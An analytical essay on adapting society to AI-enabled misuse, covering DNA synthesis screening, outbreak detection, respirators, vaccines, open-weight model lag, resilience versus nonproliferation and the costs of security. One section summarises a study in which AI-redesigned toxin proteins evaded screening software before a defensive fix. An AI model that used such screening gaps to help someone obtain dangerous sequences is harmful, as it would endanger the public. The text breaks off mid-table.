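NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Suppliers must use screening software verified by NIST, check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the software and the suppliers with simulated attacks. A researcher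 who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, 25 years after the poliovirus experiment.

The rules don't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both covered and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to start. A future president could also change the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy because it would make misuse harder, and hoped it would lead companies to screen all their customers.

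Congress could extend the rules to all DNA suppliers. A Senate bill described in National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require them to screen orders and customers, and the House has a similar bill. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting such a law, together with Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The proposal would place more requirements on DNA companies than on AI developers, which may have made it easier for the developers to sign.

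Britain and the European Union are further behind. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that ministers are considering a law. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that includes biosecurity safeguards. By mid-2026 negotiations between the EU's institutions had not fully begun, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*.

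Foreign suppliers matter just as much, because customers can order from abroad. ChinaTalk says that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and proposes that Washington and Beijing discuss screening in their talks on AI. Market pressure may lead some foreign suppliers to screen without a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers. This gives companies without American customers no reason to screen.

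### How much protection does partial screening give?

The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those passed the test, 72% of all suppliers would offer real protection. That would usually obstruct a buyer who chose a supplier at random, but it would do little against one who knew which suppliers to avoid.

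Sentinel Bio therefore also wants what it calls strategic ambiguity, meaning that public information shouldn't reveal which companies might let a dangerous order through. This makes the defense stronger but harder for outsiders to evaluate. A government could publish the overall share of simulated orders that suppliers stopped, without naming the suppliers.

The consortium's 80% and Sentinel Bio's 80% also measure different things. A few large companies can have most of the capacity while many small ones remain outside the scheme. Capacity is a good measure of how much legitimate business gets checked. The number of companies that don't screen is a better measure of the opportunities for misuse, because someone who needs only one order can try any of them.

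Screening can also lead to arrests, a benefit not included in these figures, because a blocked order gives investigators a name, an address and a payment record. Monrad and colleagues expect reporting such orders to become an increasingly important complement to refusing them. They doubt that screening sequences will be enough on its own, because laboratory techniques and AI are both improving. They say they would give up measures they have long supported if those measures stopped working. Sentinel Bio has started a program to protect other parts of the supply chain, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and stocks of live pathogens.

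### Repairing a gap in the screening software

Screening by comparison works best when a dangerous sequence resembles one in the database. AI design tools can propose a protein that might act like a known toxin but has a quite different sequence. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft began testing whether screening software would detect such redesigns, and they published the results in *Science* in October 2025.

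Researchers working only on computers used publicly available AI tools to generate more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern. They ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs, some of which missed many of the redesigns. The researchers told the software's makers and a few government and biosecurity specialists before anyone else, and together they developed and distributed improvements over about ten months. The upgraded programs caught about 97% of the redesigns that seemed most likely to work.

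Here defenders found a weakness, agreed on a fix and installed it before any known misuse. They could move quickly because a few programs screen orders for many companies, so one update covers many customers. The researchers also gave the most sensitive data to an independent biosecurity organisation, which decides who may see it. That may keep the published fix from helping attackers in the way that published details about PHP and Plex did.

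The repair was incomplete. About 3% of the most plausible redesigns still passed screening, and nobody made the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many of them would have been dangerous. Design tools have also improved since then. Monrad and colleagues warn that the latest AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate without further updates. Developers therefore have to keep improving sequence screening, and they have to invent the attacks they test it against. Customer identity checks are less affected by better design tools, because a stranger with no laboratory is suspicious however cleverly a model has designed the sequence.

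### Detecting an outbreak early

Every week of earlier warning reduces the number of people already infected if prevention fails. If cases double every four days, an outbreak noticed three weeks earlier has had 5.25 fewer doublings, so it is about 38 times smaller.

Doctors usually notice a new disease when they can't explain several patients' symptoms. Routine tests don't help much then because most look for one known pathogen. *Metagenomic sequencing* instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sewage sample or nasal swab. Software can then look for a pathogen nobody was expecting or, without relying on a list of known threats, for any sequence that becomes more common week after week.

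Some monitoring for new pathogens already exists on a small scale. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collects swabs from arriving travellers who volunteer, and wastewater from aircraft. It found one version of the omicron variant of covid-19 a week before anyone else reported it in the United States, and a second version 43 days before anyone else. SecureBio runs metagenomic sequencing on wastewater from several American cities. Most of the world's cities have no similar monitoring, and a virus that starts in one of them may spread widely before it reaches a monitored airport.

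More sensitive tests give less extra warning than one might expect. An outbreak that starts with one infected person in a city and doubles every four days takes about 40 days to reach 1,000 infections. If a monitoring system first detects the virus at that point, a test ten times as sensitive would detect it at 100 infections, about 13 days sooner. Cutting the time between collecting a sample and reading the results from two weeks to one would gain another seven days and would require no new science.

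Warnings also help only if governments act on them. A new genetic sequence in sewage is ambiguous, so officials may wait until people get sick before they close a school or recommend masks. Deciding in advance which findings justify which measures would prevent some of that delay.

### Protective equipment and indoor air

A good respirator filters particles from the air whatever virus they carry. An N95, the standard American disposable type, filters out at least 95% of test particles when it fits properly. Reusable rubber respirators with replaceable filters can filter out more and last for years in storage, but they are less comfortable and muffle speech.

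Protective equipment exists, but a country can't get enough of it once everyone else wants it too. In early 2020 the US government's stockpile held about 12 million usable N95 respirators. Officials estimated that the health system might need 3.5 billion in a severe pandemic, nearly 300 times as many. Governments therefore have to buy protective equipment before an outbreak and store it where nurses, power station staff and food workers can get it within days.

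People also have to wear a respirator correctly, but cleaner indoor air protects them without any effort on their part. Buildings can bring in more outdoor air, pass indoor air through filters, or use ultraviolet lamps to inactivate microbes. A simple model of infection in a room is

P = 1 − e^(−D)

P is the chance that a person becomes infected, and D is the dose they breathe in, scaled so that a dose of 1 infects about 63% of people. If air mixes evenly, D is inversely proportional to the supply of clean air. If an hour in a classroom carries a 20% risk of infection, the dose is about 0.22. Six times as much clean air cuts the dose to about 0.04 and the risk to just under 4%.

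Trials of ultraviolet lamps in real buildings have had mixed results. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13% of susceptible children caught the disease in Philadelphia classrooms with the lamps, compared with 54% in classrooms without them. Later school trials found smaller effects or none, possibly because the children also infected each other on buses and at home, where there were no lamps. A randomised trial in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no significant reduction in respiratory infections on its main measure.

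Partial measures can still stop an epidemic when combined. Suppose each infected person infects three others. If masks prevent 30% of infections, that number falls to 2.1. If cleaner air prevents 40% of the remaining infections, it falls to 1.26, and if staying home when ill prevents 25% of those still left, it falls to about 0.95. Each case then causes fewer than one new case on average, so the outbreak shrinks.

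Few buildings are ready to supply enough clean air during an outbreak. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for how much a building should provide, but following it is voluntary in most places. Portable filters can reach a classroom in days if someone has stored them. Better ventilation usually has to wait for a renovation, so protecting most shared indoor space would take many years.

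### Vaccines and the 100 Days Mission

In 2021, the G7 backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have safe and effective vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international funder of vaccine research, leads much of the vaccine work.

Work done before the outbreak would have to provide most of the time savings. Researchers would develop a prototype vaccine for each main virus family and test its safety in people. When a new virus appeared, they would change only the part of the vaccine specific to that virus. Hospitals would already have approved trial plans, and factories would already know how to make that type of vaccine. Without this preparation, a developer has to do most of these jobs for the first time during the emergency.

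Preparation can greatly speed up the response to an outbreak. When Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, in January 2025, researchers began a vaccine trial four days later because they already had doses of a candidate vaccine in storage. No one can prepare this precisely for a virus that doesn't exist yet, but a prototype vaccine for another virus in the same family would give researchers a starting point.

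Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that having covid-19 vaccines within 100 days could have prevented more than 8 million deaths in the first year of vaccination, assuming factories could have kept up with the earlier start. Political support is also unreliable. In August 2025 the US health department began ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth about $500 million, although mRNA vaccines are among the fastest to adapt to a new virus.

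Even a vaccine that meets the 100-day target would arrive late in a fast epidemic. The 100 days start when someone recognizes the threat and end when the first doses are ready, before most people have had one. If cases double every four days, they double 25 times in 100 days, which would turn one case into 33 million in an unlimited population. If masks and cleaner air slowed the doubling time to eight days, one case would become about 6,000. A vaccine program could then still prevent most of the deaths, so the target is much more useful when other defenses slow the spread.

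### Is offense favored whatever the defenders' AI can do?

People who think there is time to adapt point out that an attacker must complete many steps outside a computer. ChinaTalk calls DNA suppliers one of the few chokepoints between knowing how to make something and being able to make it. Most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed with or without AI, and Aum Shinrikyo failed despite having trained scientists. Few people want to kill indiscriminately. On this view, AI has made one part of a difficult project easier, while screening of DNA orders is about to make another part harder.

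AI may also help defenders. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that using AI to expand biosecurity solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threats AI creates. AI models could help read sequencing data, spot suspicious orders and design vaccines.

Those who think offense has a lasting advantage reply that physical obstacles aren't fixed either. A person may need less skill if a contract laboratory or a robot does the work, which is why Sentinel Bio wants to secure those services. The novices' failure is also weak evidence that a trained biologist or a state would fail. And Pilz and colleagues argue that a harmful agent may be easier to design than its cure, which could be true whichever side has the better model.

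Moderna finished designing its covid-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genome became public. American regulators authorised it 342 days after the genome's release. If AI had done the design instantly, it would have saved less than 1% of that time. AI could speed up later stages, for example by choosing candidates that are more likely to pass their trials, but people still need weeks to develop immunity and trial staff have to watch for side effects. So having a better model than the attacker helps a defender much less here than in software, where finding the flaw is often a large part of the work.

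Vaccines and most drugs have to be designed for a particular agent, as the pessimists' argument assumes, but respirators, air filters and isolating infected people don't require anyone to understand how the agent works. The more a society relies on these barriers, the less the attacker's advantage in design matters. Societies now rely on them very little outside hospitals, so the pessimists have the stronger argument for the next few years. Their case will be weaker if governments stockpile respirators and improve air filtration in buildings.

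### Which defenses don't depend on how capable AI becomes?

| Defense | Coverage in late 2026 | Time needed | Must it recognise the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking DNA sequences | Voluntary for most suppliers; US rules for federally funded buyers are being phased in | US rules in full force in October 2027; software needs regular updates | Yes |
| Checking DNA customers | As above | As above | No |
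| Sequencing sewage and swabs | Small programs in some countries | Years to build; days or weeks per result | No, if it looks for anything that is spreading |
| Respirators | Limited stockpiles | Governments must buy them before an outbreak | No |
| Cleaner indoor air | Few buildings | Days for portable filters; years for renovations | No |
| Vaccines | Known diseases and some prototypes | 326 days for covid-19; the target is 100 | Yes |

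Respirators and clean air come closest to working regardless of how capable AI becomes, because filters catch particles by their physical properties. Screening software, by contrast, can fail to recognise a protein that an AI model has redesigned. But people take masks off to eat, and neither masks nor filters help much against a disease that spreads through food or water.

Sequencing to detect unusual growth is nearly as robust, because an epidemic has to spread to do widespread harm. But it provides only a warning, so its value depends on which other defenses are ready. Customer checks and controls on pathogen stocks also don't require defenders to recognise a new design, but AI could help someone forge documents or deceive the staff who do the checks. These controls are more reliable when a supplier confirms a customer's identity with their institution instead of relying on documents the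 customer sends.

Clean air and respirators are also the defenses that depend least on when a dangerous AI model appears. A government can start on them now without knowing which capability to expect. They would reduce deaths from ordinary influenza in the meantime, so they would have some value even if nobody ever attempted an attack. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University makes a similar case for spending more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, because they help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate.

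## Is there enough time to adapt before a capability is cheap?

A government can stockpile respirators without knowing which AI capability to expect, but most defenses start only when people know what the threat is. Whether those defenses are ready in time depends on how long the capability takes to spread and how long institutions take to change.

### How long the buffer lasts

In early 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months in general ability. Later that year, they trailed by six to seven months in cyber skills. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. By that count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

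These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. A measured lag of four months could then mean a real one of nearly eight. The post also notes that private benchmarks may overstate the lag, because testers often run open models through outside companies, which may degrade the models' performance.

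*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says the lag has probably shrunk since 2024, when Epoch AI put it at 5 to 22 months depending on the task. With early warning, a buffer of about a year seems a reasonable guess.

### Chip cards

A card's magnetic stripe gives the same data at every swipe, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip holds a secret key and uses it to compute a new code for each payment, so a thief can't reuse a recorded code. French banks had put chips in all their cards by the early 1990s, and in 1996 Europay, Mastercard and Visa published an international standard for chip cards called EMV.

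British banks tested chip cards with PINs in Northampton in 2003. From January 2005, a shop or bank that had not upgraded was liable for any fraud that a chip would have prevented. By February 2006, most customers had to enter a PIN. According to the banking industry, losses on counterfeit British cards rose from about £130 million in 2004 to £170 million in 2008, then fell to £48 million in 2010. They rose at first because thieves copied the cards' magnetic stripes and used the duplicates in countries where shops didn't read chips. Fraud by phone and internet, which a chip can't prevent, more than doubled between 2004 and 2008, though people were also shopping online more.

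The United States was one of the countries where copied stripes still worked. American banks had little reason to issue chip cards until shops could read them, and shops had little reason to buy new terminals until customers had chip cards. In August 2011 Visa announced a liability rule like Britain's that would start in October 2015. Public pressure grew in late 2013, when thieves stole the details of 40 million cards from the retailer Target. Just over half of American in-person card payments used chips in 2018, according to EMVCo, which manages the standard. The card networks gave fuel stations until 2021 because new pumps were expensive.

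### Encrypted web traffic

If a web page isn't encrypted, people who control the network it crosses can read or alter it. Netscape released the first widely used protocol for encrypting web traffic in 1995. Banks and online shops used it for passwords and payments, but most other sites didn't use it. Site owners usually had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it.

Security specialists had long known that if a site encrypted only its login page, someone on the same open Wi-Fi network as a user could take over that user's account. In October 2010 a programmer released Firesheep, a free browser add-on that did this in a couple of clicks. Facebook offered full encryption as an option three months later, but didn't make it the default for everyone until 2013.

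In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic American and British intelligence agencies were collecting, which gave many more sites a reason to encrypt. In December 2015 the non-profit Let's Encrypt began offering the public free certificates that software could install and renew automatically. In January 2017 Google's Chrome browser started labelling unencrypted pages that asked for passwords as "not secure". Around then, the encrypted share of pages loaded by Firefox users passed half, and by the end of the year it was about two thirds.

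### Comparing the two clocks

| Adaptation | Starting point | Main push for adoption | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip cards, Britain | EMV standard, 1996 | Banks' national program and 2005 liability rule | 10 years until most customers had to use a PIN |
| Chip cards, United States | EMV standard, 1996 | 2015 liability rule | 22 years to half of in-person payments |
| Web encryption | Netscape's protocol, 1995 | Snowden's disclosures, free certificates, browser warnings | 22 years to half of pages loaded |
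| Email authentication | DMARC standard, 2012 | Google and Yahoo's rules | 12 years until they required it of bulk senders |
| Software patching | Release of a patch | Known attacks | 32 days (median) for firewalls and similar equipment |
| Vaccines | Publication of the covid-19 genome | Pandemic | 326 days to the first authorisation backed by a large trial |

The periods in the table end at different stages of adaptation. A vaccine is authorised before most people have had a dose, and the patching figure leaves out the many flaws that organisations hadn't fully fixed within a year. Counting from the first standard also makes institutions look slower than they can be, since few people in 1995 saw a need to encrypt ordinary web pages. Chips took about seven years from Visa's announcement to handle half of American in-person payments, and encryption took about three and a half years from Snowden's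 disclosures to cover half of web pages. Even the shorter period is about ten times a four-month lag.

If adaptation takes longer than the buffer, the targets are exposed for roughly the difference. With a 12-month buffer, an adaptation that takes 42 months leaves them exposed for 30 months. Delaying the capability by another six months would reduce this to 24, whereas adapting twice as fast would reduce it to 9. But if the adaptation takes only 15 months, the same six-month delay removes the exposure entirely. Short delays help most when defenders have nearly finished by the end of the buffer, and do little for a country that needs a decade to replace its equipment.

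### What made some adaptations fast

Adaptation goes faster when few people have to agree to it. Google and Yahoo could impose email authentication on bulk senders because they ran so many inboxes. The American switch to chip cards involved thousands of banks and millions of shops, and it stalled until a few card networks changed who paid for fraud. Such liability rules work best when the organisation that bears the loss can also prevent it, so they can push a shop to buy a new terminal but can't get it to redesign the card.

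Automatic deployment removes even more decisions. A website owner who set up Let's Encrypt's software once didn't have to think about certificates again, and a Firefox user doesn't have to decide whether to install each security fix. Vaccines and chip terminals can't spread this way because somebody has to make and deliver each one.

A visible crisis helps persuade people who have been putting off the work, but it's rarely enough by itself. Snowden's disclosures didn't lower the price of a certificate, and the theft from Target didn't supply shops with terminals. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. They think adaptation also requires institutions with enough money and technical skill, and often cooperation between countries. Thieves could still use copied British cards, for example, in countries where shops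 relied on the stripe.

A more basic drawback of relying on a crisis is that it usually comes after the harm has begun, so people may not act during the adaptation buffer. Programmers did repair much of the world's software before the year 2000, when many programs would have misread the date, but they knew exactly when the programs would fail. Nobody can give hospitals or water companies such a date for an AI capability, so they will find it harder to justify spending money before an attack. A public demonstration of the capability or a legal deadline might partly substitute for a known date.

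### Resilience or nonproliferation?

The slow adaptations seem to be a reason to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for this on the grounds that biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure favor the attacker, so society can't count on defenders to catch up.

Toner objects that such restrictions would have to become more intrusive as the capability got cheaper. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors would only have to watch a few large stores of uranium. Eventually the traces in ordinary soil would be enough for a weapon, and inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. AI is closer to this imaginary case than to real nuclear weapons.

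However, Toner supports keeping frontier models private for a while, since this lengthens the adaptation buffer. She has also found that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two, or to stop China from stealing American models. Her disagreement with them is mostly about emphasis, but Hendrycks and his co-authors clearly intend the restrictions to last.

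She concedes that the buffer could be too short or the necessary changes too difficult, and that AI-aided attacks could then do enormous damage. She claims only that using the buffer well is a better bet than trying to prevent access forever. Her claim applies to people misusing AI and not to AI systems escaping human control, where she is much less confident that society could adapt.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single point of control, whereas resilience spreads defenses across society. If governments rely mainly on restricting access, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat the policy everywhere at once. Hospitals, banks and DNA suppliers could instead each have their own defenses, so that if one failed, the others would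 still work.

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about restricting liberty. They call a policy "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before any harm has been demonstrated, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. To keep dangerous models from spreading, governments might have to license each release and ban some open-weight models. The American government once tried to restrict encryption software in a similar way, saying that the software would help criminals, but later gave up most of those controls. Online banking and shopping now depend on encryption.

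Kapoor and Narayanan cite automated tools that have found software flaws at a superhuman scale for years as a precedent for resilience. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders benefited more because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier changes were painful. When malicious software first began to spread over the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. The next change could be rougher, because a model that can also write a working attack helps criminals more than a tool that only finds flaws.

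A short lag makes both policies less effective, and this is the central difficulty for their argument. They reason that if restrictions can gain only a few months, resilience is the urgent priority. This follows, but a few months is also very little time to make schools and power companies resilient. They attribute the American government's poor record on resilience partly to the number of decision-makers who would have to cooperate, and the history of chip cards suggests that this obstacle is serious. Restricting a model can be much quicker, because its developer can decide in a day not to publish it.

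A defense that relies on a chokepoint can work well if attackers can't easily get around it. Pressure on spammers' banks, for example, worked better than shutting down their servers. Many of the best forms of resilience also rely on chokepoints, such as DNA suppliers and the companies that update browsers. A laboratory or a supply of DNA is harder for attackers to replace than a restricted AI model, because a comparable model currently becomes available to download within months.

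Bernardi and colleagues treat adaptation as a complement to limits on AI. Özcan and colleagues likewise would let developers publish a model only after showing that its release is safe enough, while governments invest in public preparedness. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers abilities that users add to a model after release with better tools and techniques. It suggests resilience as protection against risks that other forms of governance miss or aren't yet ready to handle.

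Combining delay with adaptation is the most defensible position, but the right balance depends on the threat. If software companies need another three months to finish repairs, holding back a model for that long is well worth it. For an engineered pathogen, a three-month delay would barely affect a ten-year program of building renovation. Governments would have to restrict the dangerous models for much longer or control the physical materials in the meantime, and controls on materials are more likely to last. In both cases, a delay requires cooperation from developers in several countries, because a single open release would end it.

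Restrictions can also slow defenders. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models can strengthen society's resilience in ways that closed ones can't. For example, a hospital could run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to an outside company. If a delay keeps such models from hospitals as well as criminals, governments need to give hospitals some other form of access.

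### What if several capabilities arrive at once?

Kapoor and Narayanan were answering an essay by the journalist Derek Thompson, who doubted that AI would behave like earlier technologies. He worried that it could quickly become dangerous in many new areas, with abilities that even its developers hadn't foreseen. Unlike an engine, a general-purpose model can improve at programming, biology and persuasion in the same release, so several buffers may start on the same day.

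A backlog can build up even if each capability, taken alone, leaves enough time. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears every six months, each has a 12-month buffer, and the same team needs nine months to deal with each one. The team finishes with the first capability after nine months. It can't start on the second until then, so it finishes with that one 12 months after it appeared, just in time. It is three months late for the third and a year late for the sixth. The delay keeps growing because new capabilities appear faster than the team can deal with them.

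Two such teams would deal with every capability in nine months, so governments could avoid some of the problem by hiring more people. Different threats also often need different people. For example, a bank's fraud department and a DNA supplier don't compete for staff. But the people who maintain a program are hard to replace quickly, and a legislature can pass only a limited number of laws in a year. After the disclosures of October 2026, an organisation that used both PHP and GitLab had to check and update both at the same time, perhaps with a single technician.

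General defenses reduce the backlog because one project can protect against many capabilities. Cleaner air works against many airborne diseases, and calling back on a known number works against both cloned voices and forged emails. This is a reason to start with such measures even if a specialised defense would be slightly better against any single threat.

The objection is most worrying if other crises arrive at the same time. Toner says she doesn't like our chances if society must face several new kinds of misuse within a few years, along with economic disruption, international turmoil and the possible loss of control over AI. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of mass unemployment leading to political instability, which would be harder to fix than the first job losses. A society that falls behind on such a threat can't simply return to it later.

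### What governments now fund as resilience

Britain announced one of the largest recent packages on 24 October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £415 million for protection against AI-related threats:

| Program | Funding | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab; £65 million for disease surveillance, vaccines and treatments |
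| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing AI models and developing technical standards |
| Vulnerability centre | £70 million | Using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Cyber defenses that use AI agents, including £25 million for British companies |

OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised the AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million, mostly in computing power and credits for using their models. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says the lab will be an independent non-profit and will start by working to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. Both goals are useful, but the lab's initial plans leave out respirators and cleaner air, which would do more to slow an epidemic in its first weeks.

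Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had taken websites offline because of the PHP flaws, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The flaws probably made the spending easier to defend, but the government is unlikely to have planned the whole package in two days. Money for finding weaknesses also doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix them. For example, the vulnerability centre could tell a small hospital about hundreds of flaws that its technician has no time to repair.

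Part of the AI Security Institute's work is already called resilience. It includes a program that studies how people and businesses use AI, and whether AI agents acting on their own could destabilize financial markets. This research could help the government choose which defenses to build first, but it doesn't protect anyone directly.

Researchers are also giving resilience more attention. In May 2026, AI developers, government institutes, academics and campaigners met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting consensus statement, with over 100 contributors from 13 countries, made societal resilience its fourth main area, alongside assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The contributors made resilience more prominent because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was failing.

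The contributors' proposals include faster repair of software flaws, wider screening of DNA orders and shared reporting of AI incidents, much as rival aircraft makers pool accident data. They also want better ways to trace harmful models and help institutions recover from attacks. The statement sets research priorities but has no funding or legal force. The contributors say existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which suggests that governments and companies need to use those methods as well as pay for research into new ones.

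Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see the American government take concrete action, even on measures with broad support such as transparency and auditing requirements. They mention a letter in which members of Congress urged better coordination on cyber risks, but the letter provided no funding. The new American rules on DNA screening are an exception, although they don't take full effect until October 2027.

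The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested. The British government would need to set targets for results as well as spending to find out whether the British programs work. It could measure how many hospitals fix a serious flaw within a week of learning about it, or how many days pass between the first infections in a simulated outbreak and an official warning. If the AI Security Institute also estimated when each new capability would become widely available, ministers could see which defenses were likely to be late.

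## What does adaptation cost, and who pays?

Britain's £415 million package is a visible cost of adapting to AI, but many other costs never appear in a budget. People spend time on security checks, filters block genuine messages, and viewers stop believing real recordings. So a low rate of successful attacks doesn't show that a capability has become harmless, because people may be paying heavily to keep the rate low. The full burden is the remaining harm plus the cost of defense:

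burden = N × p × L + D

N × p × L is the expected harm, as before, and D is what everyone gives up each year to limit it, in money, time and mistakes. In the earlier example, better defenses cut a cheap attack's success rate to 0.2% and annual losses to $2 million. If those defenses cost an extra $30 million a year, the burden is $32 million. The defenses are worth having because losses would be $100 million without them. But losses were $1 million when the capability was new and expensive, so its spread has left society $31 million a year worse off.

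Spam can cost its recipients more than it earns the sender. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, uses the example of the Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign, which brought in about $2,700. If 1% of its 350 million messages reached an inbox and each took two seconds to deal with, recipients lost 1,944 hours. At $14.50 an hour, twice the American minimum wage, that time is worth $28,188. The 1% is Herley's assumption, and it is high for a large webmail service. If every recipient had been as well protected as the researchers' Gmail accounts, the loss would have been about 14 hours. Filters can save nearly all of this time, but somebody has to run them, and they block some genuine mail.

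### Time spent on security checks

Many websites use *CAPTCHAs*, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, to keep out automated visitors. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) followed more than 3,600 people for 13 months as they created accounts or recovered passwords. They took about two seconds to tick a box and about ten to pick out images. The study estimates that people have spent 819 million hours on this kind of CAPTCHA, and concludes that websites should stop using it.

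At $14.50 an hour, the ten seconds a visitor spends on a CAPTCHA are worth about 4 cents, or $40 per thousand puzzles. Criminals can pay a service roughly $1 to $3 to solve a thousand, so the check costs honest visitors far more than it costs attackers. Programs can also solve the puzzles. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), people took 9 to 15 seconds to type distorted letters, while programs in earlier research had needed less than one second.

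The same study, with 1,400 participants, found that many people give up when they encounter a CAPTCHA, and that the rate depends on their task. In a test published by the marketing company SEOmoz in 2009, Casey Henry compared three months with CAPTCHAs and three months without them on 50 websites. With CAPTCHAs, spam submissions fell from 91 to 11, but 159 other attempts to submit a form failed. If half of those came from real customers, the websites lost about one customer for each spam message they stopped.

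Extra login steps can save users more time than they take if websites rarely ask for them. Google enrolled over 150 million people in two-step login in 2021 and reported half as many break-ins to their accounts. Suppose that 1% of users would otherwise suffer a break-in each year and spend ten hours recovering from it. Halving that risk would save the average user three minutes a year. Entering a 15-second code every working day would take about an hour a year, while entering one only on an unfamiliar device, perhaps four times a year, would take one minute.

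When a bank holds a £10,000 payment for four days, the customer loses only about £5.50 in interest at a rate of 5%. The customer can lose far more if the money was meant for a house deposit or a small company's wages.

### Is it rational to ignore security advice?

Herley argues that it often is. Everyone who follows a piece of advice pays for it in time, but it benefits only the people who would otherwise have become victims. It is worth following only if

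cost of following it < Δp × H

Δp is the reduction in a person's yearly chance of harm, and H is the size of the harm.

Herley's main example is the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing. Phishing caught about 0.37% of users a year, and Herley assumes that each victim spent ten hours dealing with it. That averages 2.22 minutes per user per year (0.0037 × 10 × 60), while checking addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year. Even if the advice prevented all phishing, following it would take 164 times as much time as it saved. For the 180 million Americans then online, he values the time spent checking at $15.9 billion a year, compared with $96 million for the victims' time.

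Including stolen money hardly changes the result. Herley put American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user, and banks refunded most of it. He also couldn't find anyone who had been saved by a browser's warning about a website's security certificate. Phishing sites rarely used certificates, so nearly every warning was a false alarm about a legitimate but badly configured website.

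Losses have grown since 2009, and some people have much more at stake than the average user. Suppose a company has a 1 in 500 chance each year of losing $129,000, the average for business email compromise in 2024, to a forged request to change a supplier's bank details. Its expected loss is $258 a year. If a clerk earning $30 an hour makes ten five-minute calls a year to confirm such requests, the calls cost $25. The advice to call back is worth following here because only a few people have to act, and only occasionally.

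An individual's calculation can also leave out harm to others. The owners of the routers that Chinese state hackers hijacked probably lost very little. If replacing a router costs its owner $60, saves her $5 and saves other people $200, she has no selfish reason to replace it, even though the total savings exceed the cost. This is a good objection to leaving updates and equipment to each owner's judgment, but it doesn't justify the advice about web addresses, because Herley compares the costs and losses of all users together. For that advice to be worth a minute a day, the harm to people other than the victims would have to be more than 160 times the victims' own lost time.

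Herley wants experts to withdraw outdated security advice, rank the rest by importance, and aim it at the people most at risk. One project he praises shows a short lesson in place of phishing pages that have been taken down, so the lesson takes time only from people who click on a bad link.

### When most alarms are false

A filter spares people from checking messages themselves, but most of its alarms can be false, as with a bank's detector of cloned voices. Suppose a filter screens a million messages, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and catches 99% of the fraudulent ones but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 990 fraudulent messages and 9,990 legitimate ones.

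| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
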